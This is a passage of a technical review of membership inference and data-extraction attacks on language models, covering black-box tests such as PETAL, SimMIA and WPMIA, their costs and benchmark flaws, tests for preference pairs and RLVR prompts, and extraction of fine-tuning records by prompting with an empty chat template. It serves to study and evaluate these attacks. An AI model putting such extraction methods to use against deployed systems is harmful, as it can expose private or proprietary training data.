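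The tester still has to convert similarities into probabilities, and she learns the conversion from an open model whose probabilities she can read. He et al. used GPT-2 xl. For each token, they recorded the similarity and the logarithm of the real token's probability, then fitted a straight line to the points. The slope was 3.83, so a similarity 0.1 higher corresponds to a probability about 1.5 times as high. Three other open models gave slopes between 3.47 and 3.68, close enough that a line fitted on one model can be used for another. The tester applies the line to the target model's similarities and averages the estimated log-probabilities. On Pythia-6.9B, PETAL reached an AUC of 0.64, the same as a test that used the real probabilities.

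Yi and Li's SimMIA works with whole words, so the tester does not need to know how the target model divides text into tokens. At each position, the tester samples the next word up to 100 times, always after the real preceding text, and averages the similarity between the sampled words and the real one. The tester then repeats the procedure with several non-members placed before the text. This step comes from ReCaLL, a probability-based test, and is based on the assumption that unfamiliar preceding text disturbs the model's predictions more for members than for non-members. For each word, the tester divides the similarity with the added text by the similarity without it. The lower the average ratio, the more likely the text is a member.

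Both steps improve SimMIA's performance. On Pythia-6.9B with 32-word texts, its AUC was 0.701, but it fell to 0.558 when Yi and Li sampled long continuations instead of single words, and to 0.574 when they left out the comparison that puts non-member texts in front of the text being tested.

### How WPMIA works

The newest of these methods is WPMIA, from September 2026. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, also sample one word at a time, but they estimate a log-probability for each word instead of averaging similarities. For the real word $x_i$ in a context $c$, the tester samples the model's next word $M$ times and computes

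$$\hat p(x_i \mid c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp\left(\frac{\cos\big(e(x_i),\,e(\hat x_j)\big)-1}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\hat x_j$ is the $j$-th sampled word, $e$ is the embedding and $\tau$ sets how much weight a similar word gets. This weighting is called a semantic kernel. With $\tau$ at 0.2, an exact match counts as 1, a word with a cosine similarity of 0.8 counts as 0.37, and an unrelated word counts as less than 0.01. If ten samples contain the real word four times, a word with similarity 0.8 three times and unrelated words three times, the estimate is 0.51, whereas counting only exact matches gives 0.40.

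The kernel makes the estimate steadier when there are few samples, since a rare word may never appear in ten of them. But it also counts words that only nearly match, so the estimate tends to be higher than the true probability however many samples the tester takes, and is better treated as a score than as a probability.

The tester averages the logarithms over the $L$ words of the text:

$$\widehat{LL}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\big(\epsilon + \hat p(x_i \mid c_i)\big),$$

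where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. She does this in three contexts: with nothing in front of the text, with several known non-members in front, and with several known members in front. The membership score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\widehat{LL}^{\,\text{non}}(x) - \widehat{LL}^{\,\text{mem}}(x)}{\widehat{LL}^{\,0}(x)}.$$

All three averages are negative. Suppose a text's average is −2.0 with nothing before it, −2.3 after non-members and −1.8 after members. The numerator is −2.3 − (−1.8) = −0.5, and dividing it by −2.0 gives a score of 0.25. A text with the same average after both sets of examples scores zero. Higher scores count as evidence of membership.

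### What it costs

Each sampled word takes one request to the model, so WPMIA needs about $3ML$ requests to test a text of $L$ words with $M$ samples per word in each of three contexts. For a 32-word text, that is 960 requests with 10 samples and 9,600 with 100. SimMIA uses two contexts and needs about two-thirds as many. PETAL needs one request per token. A tester who can read probabilities needs one pass through the model for each context.

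Niu and colleagues took only 10 samples per word from commercial models to limit the cost. Testing 240 short texts required about 240,000 requests to each model and cost $267 on GPT-5-Chat, $241 on Claude-4.5-Haiku and $78 on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Using fewer samples can make the test less accurate. On Pythia-6.9B with 32-word texts from an older benchmark, the average AUC was 0.683 at 10 samples per word and 0.845 at 100.

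Alignment data would cost far more to test because its answers are longer. Testing a 200-word answer takes 6,000 requests at 10 samples per word. Testing one such answer from each of the health assistant's 50,000 preference pairs would take 300 million requests, or about $330,000 at the average price per request that Niu and colleagues paid for GPT-5-Chat.

### What the tests score

Most published results come from two benchmarks, WikiMIA and MIMIR. WikiMIA consists of Wikipedia descriptions of events. Its members come from pages that existed before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023, so it can test any model trained between those dates on data that included Wikipedia. MIMIR takes its members from the part of The Pile that developers used for training and its non-members from the part they held out. It covers seven sources, including GitHub, arXiv and general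 web pages.

Niu and colleagues compared the methods on WikiMIA and MIMIR. The table's WikiMIA figures are averages over four open models on 32-word texts, and its MIMIR figures are averages over the seven sources for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Test | What the tester uses | AUC on WikiMIA | AUC on MIMIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaMIA | Long continuations | 0.575 | 0.552 |
| PETAL | One token per position | 0.638 | 0.688 |
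| SimMIA | Many words per position, two contexts | 0.724 | 0.698 |
| WPMIA | Many words per position, three contexts | 0.848 | 0.731 |
| Average log-probability | The model's real probabilities | 0.650 | 0.744 |

WPMIA's average on WikiMIA stays between 0.82 and 0.85 for texts of 32, 64 and 128 words, and it identifies 35% to 41% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. On MIMIR, its average ranges from 0.711 to 0.734 depending on model size, but scores vary widely between sources. On the largest model, WPMIA reached 0.953 on generated mathematics problems and 0.882 on GitHub code, but only 0.569 on general web pages and 0.560 on posts from the forum Hacker News.

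In the table, WPMIA does slightly worse on MIMIR than a simple test that uses the real probabilities, as expected, since WPMIA has to estimate them. On WikiMIA, it does far better than that test, which needs explaining because WPMIA has less information about the model.

To test commercial models, Yi and Li built WikiMIA-25, whose non-members are recent enough to use with models released in 2025. On a sample of 240 of its texts, WPMIA had an AUC of 0.910 on GPT-5-Chat, 0.782 on Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.663 on Claude-4.5-Haiku. At an FPR of 5%, it identified 67%, 37% and 22% of members, respectively. These rates are rough because the sample has only 120 non-members, so an FPR of 5% is six false positives.

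Yi and Li report an AUC of 0.867 for SimMIA on Claude-4.5-Haiku, but Niu and colleagues got 0.605 when they reran it on a sample of the same size, 240 texts. Sampling noise is too small to explain the gap, so a single published figure for a commercial model deserves little trust.

WPMIA also depends on correctly labeled examples to put in front of the text. On WikiMIA, it uses seven members and seven non-members. With correct labels, the AUC on Pythia-6.9B was 0.848. It fell to 0.798 when Niu and colleagues swapped one example from each set, and to 0.487 when they swapped three, although four of the seven in each set were still correct. Reshuffling all 14 gave 0.481. An outsider who wants to test for alignment data rarely has seven records that she knows the developer used. She can use synthetic examples instead, but they gave an AUC of 0.753.

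### Asking the model questions

In other tests, the tester asks the model about a record's content. In *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 turns each record into four multiple-choice questions, and the tester puts them to the target model. For a record about a television series, one question might ask for the series' viewer rating. If the model gets at least two of the four right, the tester classifies the record as a member.

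Chen and colleagues collected news, fiction and film data from after the models' training cutoffs, and synthetic medical records. They fine-tuned six models on half of each dataset and used the other half as non-members. The membership test's average AUC was 0.873. Facts expressed in words were easier to detect (AUC 0.880) than numbers (0.755). More elaborate questions made the test perform worse.

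The set-up is closer to alignment than a test on pretraining text is. Both halves of a dataset also come from the same collection, so members and non-members should not differ much in date. But random guessing among four options gets at least two of four questions right 26% of the time, so the rule of two right answers would label about a quarter of non-members as members. Requiring four right answers reduces this to 0.4%, but the test then misses members that the model has only partly memorized.

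A correct answer also shows only that the model can produce a fact, which may come from other training data. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by using recent and synthetic data, but someone testing a deployed model cannot choose the data. Many alignment records also contain no unusual fact to ask about. For example, a preference pair about a rental deposit differs from thousands of similar ones mainly in its wording.

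Entity-level inference tests whether the training data contained information about a particular person or organisation, rather than a specific record. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) start with a name and a few clues, such as an employer. They query the model with five sets of prompts modelled on techniques for interviewing witnesses and suspects. In one such technique, the interviewer implies that she already knows most of the story. They then compare the answers in pairs for similarity in meaning, and a trained classifier uses these similarities to predict whether the entity was in the data.

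The methods reached an AUC of 0.97 for people but did worse on organisations. Zhu and Yang also prove that no series of questions can extract information about an entity that was absent from the training data. But the proof assumes that the model has no search tools or other outside sources, and that it never produces facts about an entity it has not seen. Chatbots with web search break the first assumption. A chatbot can break the second by inventing a plausible employer for someone, which may be right by chance. Even a correct result does not show where the information came from. A patient's name could have entered the health assistant through a preference pair or through a newspaper article in the pretraining data.

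Direct questions work much better when the examples are in the model's prompt. In in-context learning, a developer puts a few worked examples in front of every user's message and leaves the weights unchanged. An outsider sees only the resulting behaviour, so she may mistake it for the effect of training. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, tested four ways to find out whether a given example is in the prompt:

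- GAP asks the model to do the task on the example, such as classifying a sentence, and counts a correct answer as a sign of membership.
- Inquiry asks the model whether it has seen the sentence before.
- Repeat gives the model the first three words and measures how close its completion is to the rest of the sentence.
- Brainwash presents the example repeatedly with a wrong answer and counts how many repetitions it takes before the model gives that answer too. An example whose right answer is already in the prompt should take more.

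GAP did poorly on capable models, which answer correctly whether or not the example is in the prompt. Brainwash works even when the service allows only fixed answers such as "positive" and "negative". On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100% is perfect, it scored over 95% against LLaMA on two datasets, and the attacks scored over 60% against GPT-3.5 on a third. These results do not carry over to training data, because the model can read the prompt examples when it answers, whereas a training record has at most slightly changed its weights.

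### Telling members from non-members without the model

A test can score well on WikiMIA by detecting when a text was written. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes classifiers that never query the model. One labeled a text a member if it contained no date later than 2022, and it identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5%. Another learned which words are typical of members and non-members from 80% of the texts, and it identified 94.7% of the members in the remaining 20%.

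The best published attack at the time caught 43.2%, and WPMIA's averages of 35% to 41% are even lower. Das and colleagues found the same problem in all eight datasets they examined, including some whose makers had tried to avoid it. One dataset compared arXiv papers from February 2023 with those from March 2023. The term "GPT-4" and a label for one conference's submissions were about 25 times as common in the March papers.

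Dates can help PETAL and SaMIA even though neither method sees labelled examples, because the date of a text affects its probability. A model trained in 2022 will assign a lower probability to a description of a 2023 election than to one of a 2012 election, even if the 2012 page was missing from its training data. A low score may therefore mean only that the text is about something new.

The 14 examples in front of the text also help WPMIA, because they carry the same difference in dates. This would explain the odd pattern in the table. On Pythia-6.9B, the examples raised WPMIA's AUC on WikiMIA from 0.588, a little below the 0.635 for real probabilities, to 0.848. On MIMIR, where members and non-members come from the same collection, the full method never beat the average for real probabilities.

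Two further experiments also suggest that the comparison does not measure membership alone. Niu and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia examples with correctly labelled GitHub code, and the AUC on WikiMIA fell to 0.565. Yi and Li found that SimMIA had an AUC of 0.777 on 32-word texts when the non-members placed before the text were those most similar to it, and 0.583 when they were the least similar. The topic of the examples should matter less if the comparison measured only membership. The methods may still detect membership as well as topic and period, but scores on WikiMIA cannot separate membership from date.

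He et al. knew of this objection but still reported results on WikiMIA as well as MIMIR, arguing that distinguishing members from non-members written later has practical uses. It may, but a tester can usually check a text's date to see whether it is newer than the model.

WikiMIA-25 has the same problem. Its members describe events that Wikipedia added in 2015 and 2016, and its non-members describe events from March to September 2025, so the gap is over eight years, compared with six in WikiMIA. Yi and Li modelled it on an earlier update, WikiMIA-24. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) got an AUC of 0.999 on WikiMIA-24 with a classifier that never queried the model. Neither Yi and Li nor Niu and colleagues list such a classifier among their baselines for WikiMIA-25.

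The scores on Pythia-6.9B also suggest that the newer benchmark is easier. With 10 samples per word, WPMIA had an AUC of 0.683 on WikiMIA and 0.890 on WikiMIA-25, though the kernel setting differed slightly between the two. With real probabilities, the AUC rose from 0.635 to 0.730. Results on commercial models are less certain still, because the benchmark's older texts are only presumed to have been in the training data. A tester cannot establish the false positive rate on such a model without texts whose membership status is known, a problem covered in a later section.

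External audits may have the same flaw. When a tester lacks verified examples, Niu and colleagues suggest using documents from after the model's cutoff as non-members and older public documents as likely members. These two groups again differ in date.

MIMIR is a better benchmark, but scores on it may also be too high. Both teams used a version that filters the held-out texts by the seven-word sequences they share with the training data. This filter removes the most ordinary non-members and can leave a group with unusual wording, which is harder for any model to predict. *CheckMIABench* (2026) uses a cleaned split of The Pile on which classifiers without access to the model do no better than chance. None of the published attacks it evaluated had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. On the version of MIMIR in the table, attacks that use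 only real probabilities have average AUCs of 0.72 to 0.74 for Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared membership tests on nine kinds of data from the open OLMo 2 models. They matched members and non-members in wording, and where possible in date and quality. A classifier that saw only the words scored between 0.48 and 0.52. The best membership test, which used probabilities, averaged 0.68, while three tests that rely on generated text averaged 0.49, 0.49 and 0.52. The comparison did not include SaMIA, PETAL, SimMIA or WPMIA, so it does not show how well those tests would do on matched data.

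They did include ReCaLL, which introduced the idea of putting non-members in front of the text, and its AUC averaged 0.46. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.10, so it ranked members below non-members nine times out of ten. The problems all follow the same format, and the non-members in front served as worked examples that helped the model predict members instead of disturbing it. A tester unaware of this reversal would misclassify most records. SimMIA and WPMIA make the same kind of comparison, and much alignment data also has a fixed format, so the same reversal could affect them.

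Choosing members carelessly can make a test look better or worse than it is. When Shi and colleagues picked members at random instead of matching them, one test's AUC rose by 0.42 and another's fell by 0.31.

### From pretraining text to alignment data

SaMIA, PETAL, SimMIA and WPMIA all target pretraining text. He et al. chose it because they consider it a more common and more difficult case than fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning usually repeats each record more often, which widens the gap between members and non-members. An attacker can also fine-tune a similar model for comparison, whereas repeating a pretraining run is too expensive.

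PETAL was also tested on fine-tuning data, using two models that other developers had posted online: a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on medical conversations and a 350-million-parameter OPT model tuned on history. Its AUC was 0.87 on the medical model and 0.74 on the history model. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 20.7% and 8.9% of members, respectively. The same test with real probabilities had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.75, so hiding the probabilities gave these datasets almost no protection. Altering words, the approach borrowed from classifiers, reached an AUC of at most 0.65 on the medical model and did no better than guessing on the history model.

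Another test, in-context probing, specifically targets fine-tuned models. As Zhu and Yang summarise it, the test places related text before a record and measures how much this changes the record's probability. The related text can be similar question-and-answer pairs from public data or altered copies of the record. A text-only variant replaces the probability with similarity in meaning, as PETAL does.

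PopQuiz and PETAL both suggest that demonstrations can leave detectable traces in generated text when a model has trained on a narrow dataset. A general assistant is harder to test, and in the WildTrace experiment described earlier, even the best method did little better than guessing. PETAL also depends on training that makes the record's wording more likely, as supervised fine-tuning does. Preference training and RLVR don't necessarily do this, and the next section covers membership experiments on both.

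## Membership experiments on preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts

Researchers who train a model themselves know which records it saw, so they can measure how well a membership test works. Several teams have done this for preference pairs and RLVR prompts. Most of their tests use the model's probabilities or internal activations, and some also need a version of the model from before that training.

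### Preference pairs

Feng and colleagues built a test for preference data called PREMIA. It uses a ratio from the DPO loss, ρ, which is the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability. When testing a prompt with a single response, a high ρ suggests membership if the response is the preferred one, and a low ρ suggests it if the response is the rejected one. To test a whole pair, the tester computes $\Delta\rho = \rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$, the preferred response's ratio minus the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred response asks a tenant which country they live in, and the rejected one cites the wrong country's law. If training tripled the probability of the first and halved that of the second, the pair scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The score would be the same even if the model had almost no chance of writing either response. But the tester needs logits from both the aligned model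 and a reference model.

The experiments covered models from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B and two datasets. One contains questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, each with two answers, and the answer with more votes counts as preferred. The other contains film reviews from IMDB, and the response with positive sentiment counts as preferred. For Mistral-7B on the forum data, the AUCs were:

| What the tester looks for | After SFT | After PPO | After DPO |
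|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and preferred answer | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Prompt and rejected answer | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Whole pair | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

After PPO, the test did barely better than guessing, although the PPO model had learned the task. The reward model gave the PPO model's responses an average score of −0.77, compared with −1.04 for the DPO model and −1.92 for the original model. This comparison is biased towards PPO, which optimises that score, but it rules out failed training as the explanation for the test's poor result.

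The training settings may account for part of the gap. DPO's learning rate was about nine times PPO's and six times SFT's, and a higher rate changes the model more with each update. Feng and colleagues report AUCs rather than true positive rates at a low FPR, so it isn't clear how many pairs a tester could identify with few false positives.

Having a reference model matters more than which model it is. Six older tests, most of which use no reference model, had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.60 on the preferred forum answers after DPO. For another model, the 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, the pair AUC was 0.91 with its own SFT version as the reference and 0.88 with the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA.

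### Why DPO may expose pairs that PPO hides

DPO trains on the recorded responses, while PPO trains on responses the model writes. Feng and colleagues argue that DPO overfits the pairs, fitting them better than new data. They compare upper limits on how far each method can fall short of the best possible reward. Having only a few recorded responses to each prompt adds an error only to PPO's limit on the training pairs, and only to DPO's limit on new data. DPO therefore has a better guarantee than PPO on the training pairs but a worse one on new data.

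Under a standard model of the randomness in training, the best possible membership test compares the model's loss on a record with a threshold, and a lower loss is stronger evidence of membership. If the threshold is the same for every record and DPO's loss on a record is at least as low as PPO's, then DPO exposes that record's membership at least as much as PPO does.

The argument assumes that neither method penalises drift from the starting model, that both find the best solution to their training problem, and that the threshold is constant. Feng and colleagues call the constant threshold "quite restrictive", and their experiments used a drift penalty for both methods. The argument also compares only upper limits on the shortfalls, and a smaller upper limit does not prove a smaller shortfall. It therefore makes the experimental result plausible but does not prove that it must hold for other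 models and settings.

They also derive a bound that does not need a constant threshold and applies to any method that overfits, and they conclude that smaller datasets are riskier. But in the formula, the effect of size almost vanishes beyond a few dozen records, so the bound is little help in judging whether 5,000 pairs are riskier than 50,000.

Despite PPO's low score, the pairs do leave a trace in the reward model. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares how often reward models rank a pair correctly when it was in their training data and when it was not. For the vast majority of pairs, inclusion made a correct ranking more likely. However, someone testing the finished assistant usually cannot query the reward model.

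On the film reviews, membership was hard to detect even after DPO. The pair AUC for Mistral-7B was 0.556 after DPO and 0.513 after PPO. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the ease of the task. During DPO, the model reached over 90% accuracy at distinguishing preferred from rejected responses after a single pass over a fifth of the data. A model that has learned to prefer positive reviews will also prefer them in pairs it wasn't trained on, so members and non-members get similar scores.

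The DPO loss also gives an easy pair little further influence. Each update weights a pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is β times the difference between the two log ratios. At the start of training, $m$ is zero, so the weight is 0.5. Once $m$ reaches 3, the weight is 0.047.

Smaller models had more to learn from the reviews and revealed more about their training pairs. After DPO, the pair AUC was 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.69 for the largest. On the forum data, where the better answer is harder to recognise, it was about 0.9 for every model. These results suggest that a pair in which a nurse preferred a polite answer to a rude one should be hard to detect in the health assistant, and that a pair with an unusual choice, which the model could not have predicted from the other pairs, should be easier to detect.

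### Prompts for reinforcement learning

In RLVR, the model trains on answers it generates itself, so a tester has no fixed answer to score. For the question about the price of twelve pens, the model might count four groups of three in one answer and work out the price of a single pen in another. Training reinforces whichever answers end with the correct price, 8. The tester could score a textbook solution, but the model never trained on it.

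Liu and colleagues tried 13 variants of existing probability tests anyway. Some scored a reference solution, some scored the model's own answers, and some subtracted the score that an earlier version of the model gave. The variants' AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, and none identified more than 1.6% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

Their own test, DIBA, measures how the model's behaviour on a prompt has changed since before RLVR. The tester samples eight answers from each version, and a checker marks them, which gives the success rate before and after. She also measures how differently the two versions predict the newer model's answers. For each token, let $r$ be the older version's probability divided by the newer version's. The divergence is the average of

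$$r - \ln r - 1.$$

If both versions give a token the same probability, $r$ is 1 and the term is zero. If the newer version gives it 80% and the older one 40%, $r$ is 0.5 and the term is 0.19. Two further features average the difference in log-probability, one of them adjusted for how compressible the text is. A classifier trained on prompts of known membership combines all of these into one score. DIBA therefore requires logits, the earlier version or a close substitute, a working checker and labelled examples.

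Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics. DIBA had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.75 with GRPO, and 0.83 and 0.82 with DAPO, a variant that drops the drift penalty and skips prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. At an FPR of 0.1%, DIBA identified between 7% and 15% of members.

Those rates are less certain than they look because the test set is small. The breakdown of test prompts lists 508 in all, so one false positive would push the FPR above 0.1%. The figures therefore give the share of members that scored higher than every non-member. A few hundred non-members are too few to show that the true FPR is as low as 0.1%.

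The results depended heavily on whether the model had anything to learn from a prompt. The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55 for prompts that the model solved every time both before and after training, between 0.53 and 0.69 for prompts it never solved, and between 0.77 and 0.94 for the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model had already mastered more than a third of the test prompts. GRPO gets no reward signal from such prompts, so they change the model very little. A prompt set that is easy to detect in one model may therefore be undetectable in a more capable one.

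Most false positives were also easy prompts. Training on some problems can improve the model's answers to similar ones, so its success rate on an unseen prompt may rise as if that prompt had been in the training data. Liu and colleagues found that detection improved as the gap in success rate between training prompts and unseen ones widened. DIBA was almost perfect on one set, where GRPO raised the smaller model's success rate from 52% to 78% on members and from 41% to 46% on non-members. But the members in that set were easier even before training, so the difference in difficulty may have helped.

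The main models trained for 60 passes over the data and generated 16 answers per prompt in each pass, or 960 per prompt in total. That much repetition may exaggerate the risk, but detection doesn't require it. After two passes, the AUCs were still about 0.71 for data on following instructions and 0.70 for data on using software tools.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

A model trained on a benchmark's questions gets a misleading score on it, a problem known as contamination. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a test for this, called Self-Critique, in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*. The tester asks the model a question, shows it its own answer, and asks for a different approach. If the model was trained on the question, reinforcement learning may have narrowed it to one line of reasoning, which it will tend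 to repeat even when asked for another.

Self-Critique compares the entropy of the two answers, token by token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. The score is the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter answer's length to the longer's. A high score suggests membership. The method needs no reference model and works almost as well with only the three most likely tokens at each step. On one benchmark, using 3 tokens instead of 50 lowered the AUC from 0.716 to 0.702.

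Tao and colleagues added half the questions from two years of a mathematics competition and two sets of logic puzzles to reinforcement learning data. Self-Critique's AUC averaged 0.70 on one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.64 on another. The samples were small, with 30 questions from each competition year and 100 from each puzzle set. For one puzzle set, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.76.

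Other teams got weaker results with Self-Critique. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, followed the same design with the same two models and both kinds of puzzle, and got AUCs of 0.43 to 0.54, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 in the original paper.

Exposure during pretraining may explain some failures of membership tests, because a model has less to learn from reinforcement learning on a question that was already in its pretraining data. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K are widely present in such data. When Tao and colleagues added half of its test questions to the reinforcement learning data of a small model, the AUC for detecting them was 0.59. It was 0.88 among the tenth of the questions with the weakest signs of earlier exposure.

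Self-Critique had an AUC of 0.62 on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, after both DPO and PPO, which also complicates the comparison between the two methods. PPO trains the model on its own answers to the prompt, which Self-Critique scores. It never trains the model to reproduce the recorded responses, which PREMIA scores. PPO may therefore hide which response someone preferred but still leave weak evidence that the prompt was in the training data.

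*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the text. The tester writes several reworded versions of a question, blanks out key information in each, and records the activations. The score combines how far the activations move when the information is removed, whether they move in the same direction for the original and the rewordings, and how much they vary between paraphrases of a blanked question. LaRA needs the model's weights and some clean questions to establish normal values.

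Its AUC was 0.80 on one published model, 0.63 on another and 0.54 on a third. Each figure comes from 30 questions in that model's reinforcement learning data and 30 from a 2026 competition, so the two groups differ in source as well as membership. Simple perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is, reached 0.73 and 0.68 on the first two models, but it was close to chance in the more controlled experiments of Tao and colleagues.

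### Which signals remain with text only

All four tests use information that a text-only tester cannot see. The last column of this table is mostly deduced from how each score works, and experiments support only parts of it.

| Test | What the tester must read | What remains with text only |
|---|---|---|
| PREMIA | Logits of the model and a reference model | Almost nothing for long responses |
| DIBA | Logits of the model and its earlier version | Success rates, before and after |
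| Self-Critique | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Similarity in wording between the two answers |
| LaRA | Internal activations | Nothing |

A success rate is easy to estimate from text because each sampled answer is either right or wrong. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 18 percentage points with eight samples and 5 points with 100 samples, the latter small enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60%.

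An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that much of DIBA's signal comes from these rates. With all its features, the classifier identified 15.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Removing the three probability-based features lowered this to 11.4%, and also removing the earlier version's success rate lowered it to zero. A developer who offers only the finished model withholds both the logits and the earlier model, and in this experiment losing the earlier model reduced detection more.

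Liu and colleagues also tested DIBA without access to the target's logits, using substitute models to estimate the missing features. The results were clearly better than chance when the substitutes were trained with DAPO. With substitutes trained with GRPO, DIBA identified under 1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

A test designed for text alone does not need an earlier version of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that RLVR makes a model's answers to the same question more alike, especially for questions it trained on. After about six passes over the data, the model's answers showed at most two distinct patterns of reasoning for 45% of the training prompts they examined, compared with 22% of unseen prompts.

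Their test, Min-kNN Distance, measures this convergence. The tester samples 32 answers and computes the edit distance between every two. This is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other, divided by the length of the longer. She keeps each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest of these distances. A low average suggests membership. If half the answers to the pens question count groups of three and the other half work out the price of one pen, answers from different halves are far apart, but every answer still has a close neighbour.

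CDD, an older text-only test, compares sampled answers with the single answer the model gives when it always picks the likeliest token. It can therefore miss a second cluster of answers, which may explain why it fails. Its AUC averaged 0.47 over the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, compared with 0.70 for Min-kNN Distance.

Four of those eight were published models, and for them the comparison has the same weakness as LaRA's. The members came from each model's training data and the non-members from other collections, including difficult competitions. Hard problems may produce longer and more varied answers whether or not the model has seen them. The other four models are better evidence, because Zhang and colleagues trained them on puzzles and used newly generated puzzles as non-members. The AUCs for these four ranged from 0.57 to 0.80 and averaged 0.68. This signal is real,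 but Zhang and colleagues don't report true positive rates at a low FPR in their main results, so the signal may be too weak to support an accusation about any one prompt.

A positive result also doesn't establish exactly which prompts the model trained on, or at what stage of training. On one published model, rewording the training prompts lowered the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the test may not distinguish a prompt from a paraphrase of it. The AUC was 0.76 on a model that had only imitated answers written by an RLVR-trained model, so a positive result could come from demonstrations as well as from reinforcement learning.

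Preference pairs are much harder to test from text. A long response appears in full too rarely for the tester to estimate its probability by counting. If the service lets her supply the beginning of an answer, she can estimate the probability of each token separately, but the errors add up. For a response of 200 tokens, each with a 90% probability, she needs about 1,100 samples per token from each of the two models to measure the logarithm of ρ with a standard error of 0.2, which is enough to notice a doubling of ρ. That is about 440,000 requests for one response, or about $490 at the price per request that Niu and colleagues paid for GPT-5-Chat. Testing a pair costs twice as much, and the tester still needs a reference model.

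There appears to be no published text-only test for a whole preference pair. The nearest result is for prompts alone. Tao and colleagues found that CDD had AUCs of 0.56 after PPO and 0.46 after DPO on UltraFeedback. A tester could also show the model both responses and ask which is better, but a model that has learned what people generally prefer would answer correctly for unseen pairs too. On the film reviews, this kind of generalisation caused even a test with exact probabilities to fail.

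Models do reproduce some preferred responses in their output. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models given the beginning of a training example completed it almost exactly when a model without that data did not. After training with IPO, a close relative of DPO, two models reproduced 18.2% and 19.5% of one set of code examples. When the same examples were used only to train a reward model, the assistant tuned against it reproduced 0.9%. The comparison isn't exact, because the IPO models came from a different family, but it agrees with the pattern Feng and colleagues found in the probabilities.

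The rate also varied with the content. The IPO models reproduced only 0.6% of a second set, whose preferred completions contained invented file paths with people's names in them. Pappu and colleagues could rule out lucky guesses because they had a model that had not been trained on the examples. But an outsider who gets a near copy from a deployed assistant has to judge whether any competent model would have written the same line.

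## Alignment data that models repeat in their outputs

An outsider can extract training records that she has never seen. With an open model, a researcher can check each output against the published training data. Barbero and colleagues did this for two models, one fine-tuned on demonstrations and one trained by reinforcement learning.

### Starting from an empty conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text in a format called the chat template, which uses special markers to show where each message begins. Developers usually introduce the template after pretraining, so in the training data its markers appear almost only next to alignment data. Barbero and colleagues gave a model the template up to the point where a user's message would begin and let it continue. The model wrote a question, and usually an answer too.

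The idea comes from Magpie, a method for making training data cheaply that Xu and colleagues published in 2024. Magpie collects the questions and answers that an aligned model writes after such an opening, filters them, and uses them to fine-tune other models. Xu and colleagues suggested that some of this text might be the aligned model's own training data but left the question open.

To test this, Barbero and colleagues sampled a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose supervised fine-tuning data consists of 939,344 public question-and-answer records. They used an embedding model to find the record closest in meaning to each output, and counted the output as memorised if the similarity was at least 0.95 out of 1. They chose this threshold by reading examples at different levels of similarity.

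Two standard measures that compare texts letter by letter, with the usual threshold of 0.9, detected almost no memorisation in 100,000 outputs. By a conservative estimate, the embeddings detected at least ten times as much.

Small differences in layout explain much of the gap. One output contained a question about the size of a loan that cost 5,400 rupees in interest over three years at 12% simple interest, and gave the answer as 15,000. The closest record has nearly the same question, followed by five answer options and a short calculation. The embedding similarity is 0.97, but the letter-by-letter score is only 0.43 because the record is much longer.

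Matching by meaning also accepts pairs that differ in substance. One output describes Emily, who was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother. In the matching record, she was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister. The answers are 60 and 61 inches, yet the pair reaches the 0.95 threshold. In another pair at 0.95, both texts are series of equations with the same odd phrasing, including a row of plus signs before one answer, but they share no equations.

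Whether such a pair counts as a leak depends on what the outsider wants. A rival training a model on school mathematics can use the altered problem about as well as the original. Someone checking whether her own problem was in the data learns little, because the dataset may contain dozens of problems about children's heights.

A similarity score as high as 0.85, though below the threshold, can mean little more than a shared topic and format. An output about renting a car for a week scored 0.90 against a record about a photographer's car rental, although the costs and the question were different. A quiz question about a Kurt Weill song scored 0.75 against one about a Stephen Sondheim song.

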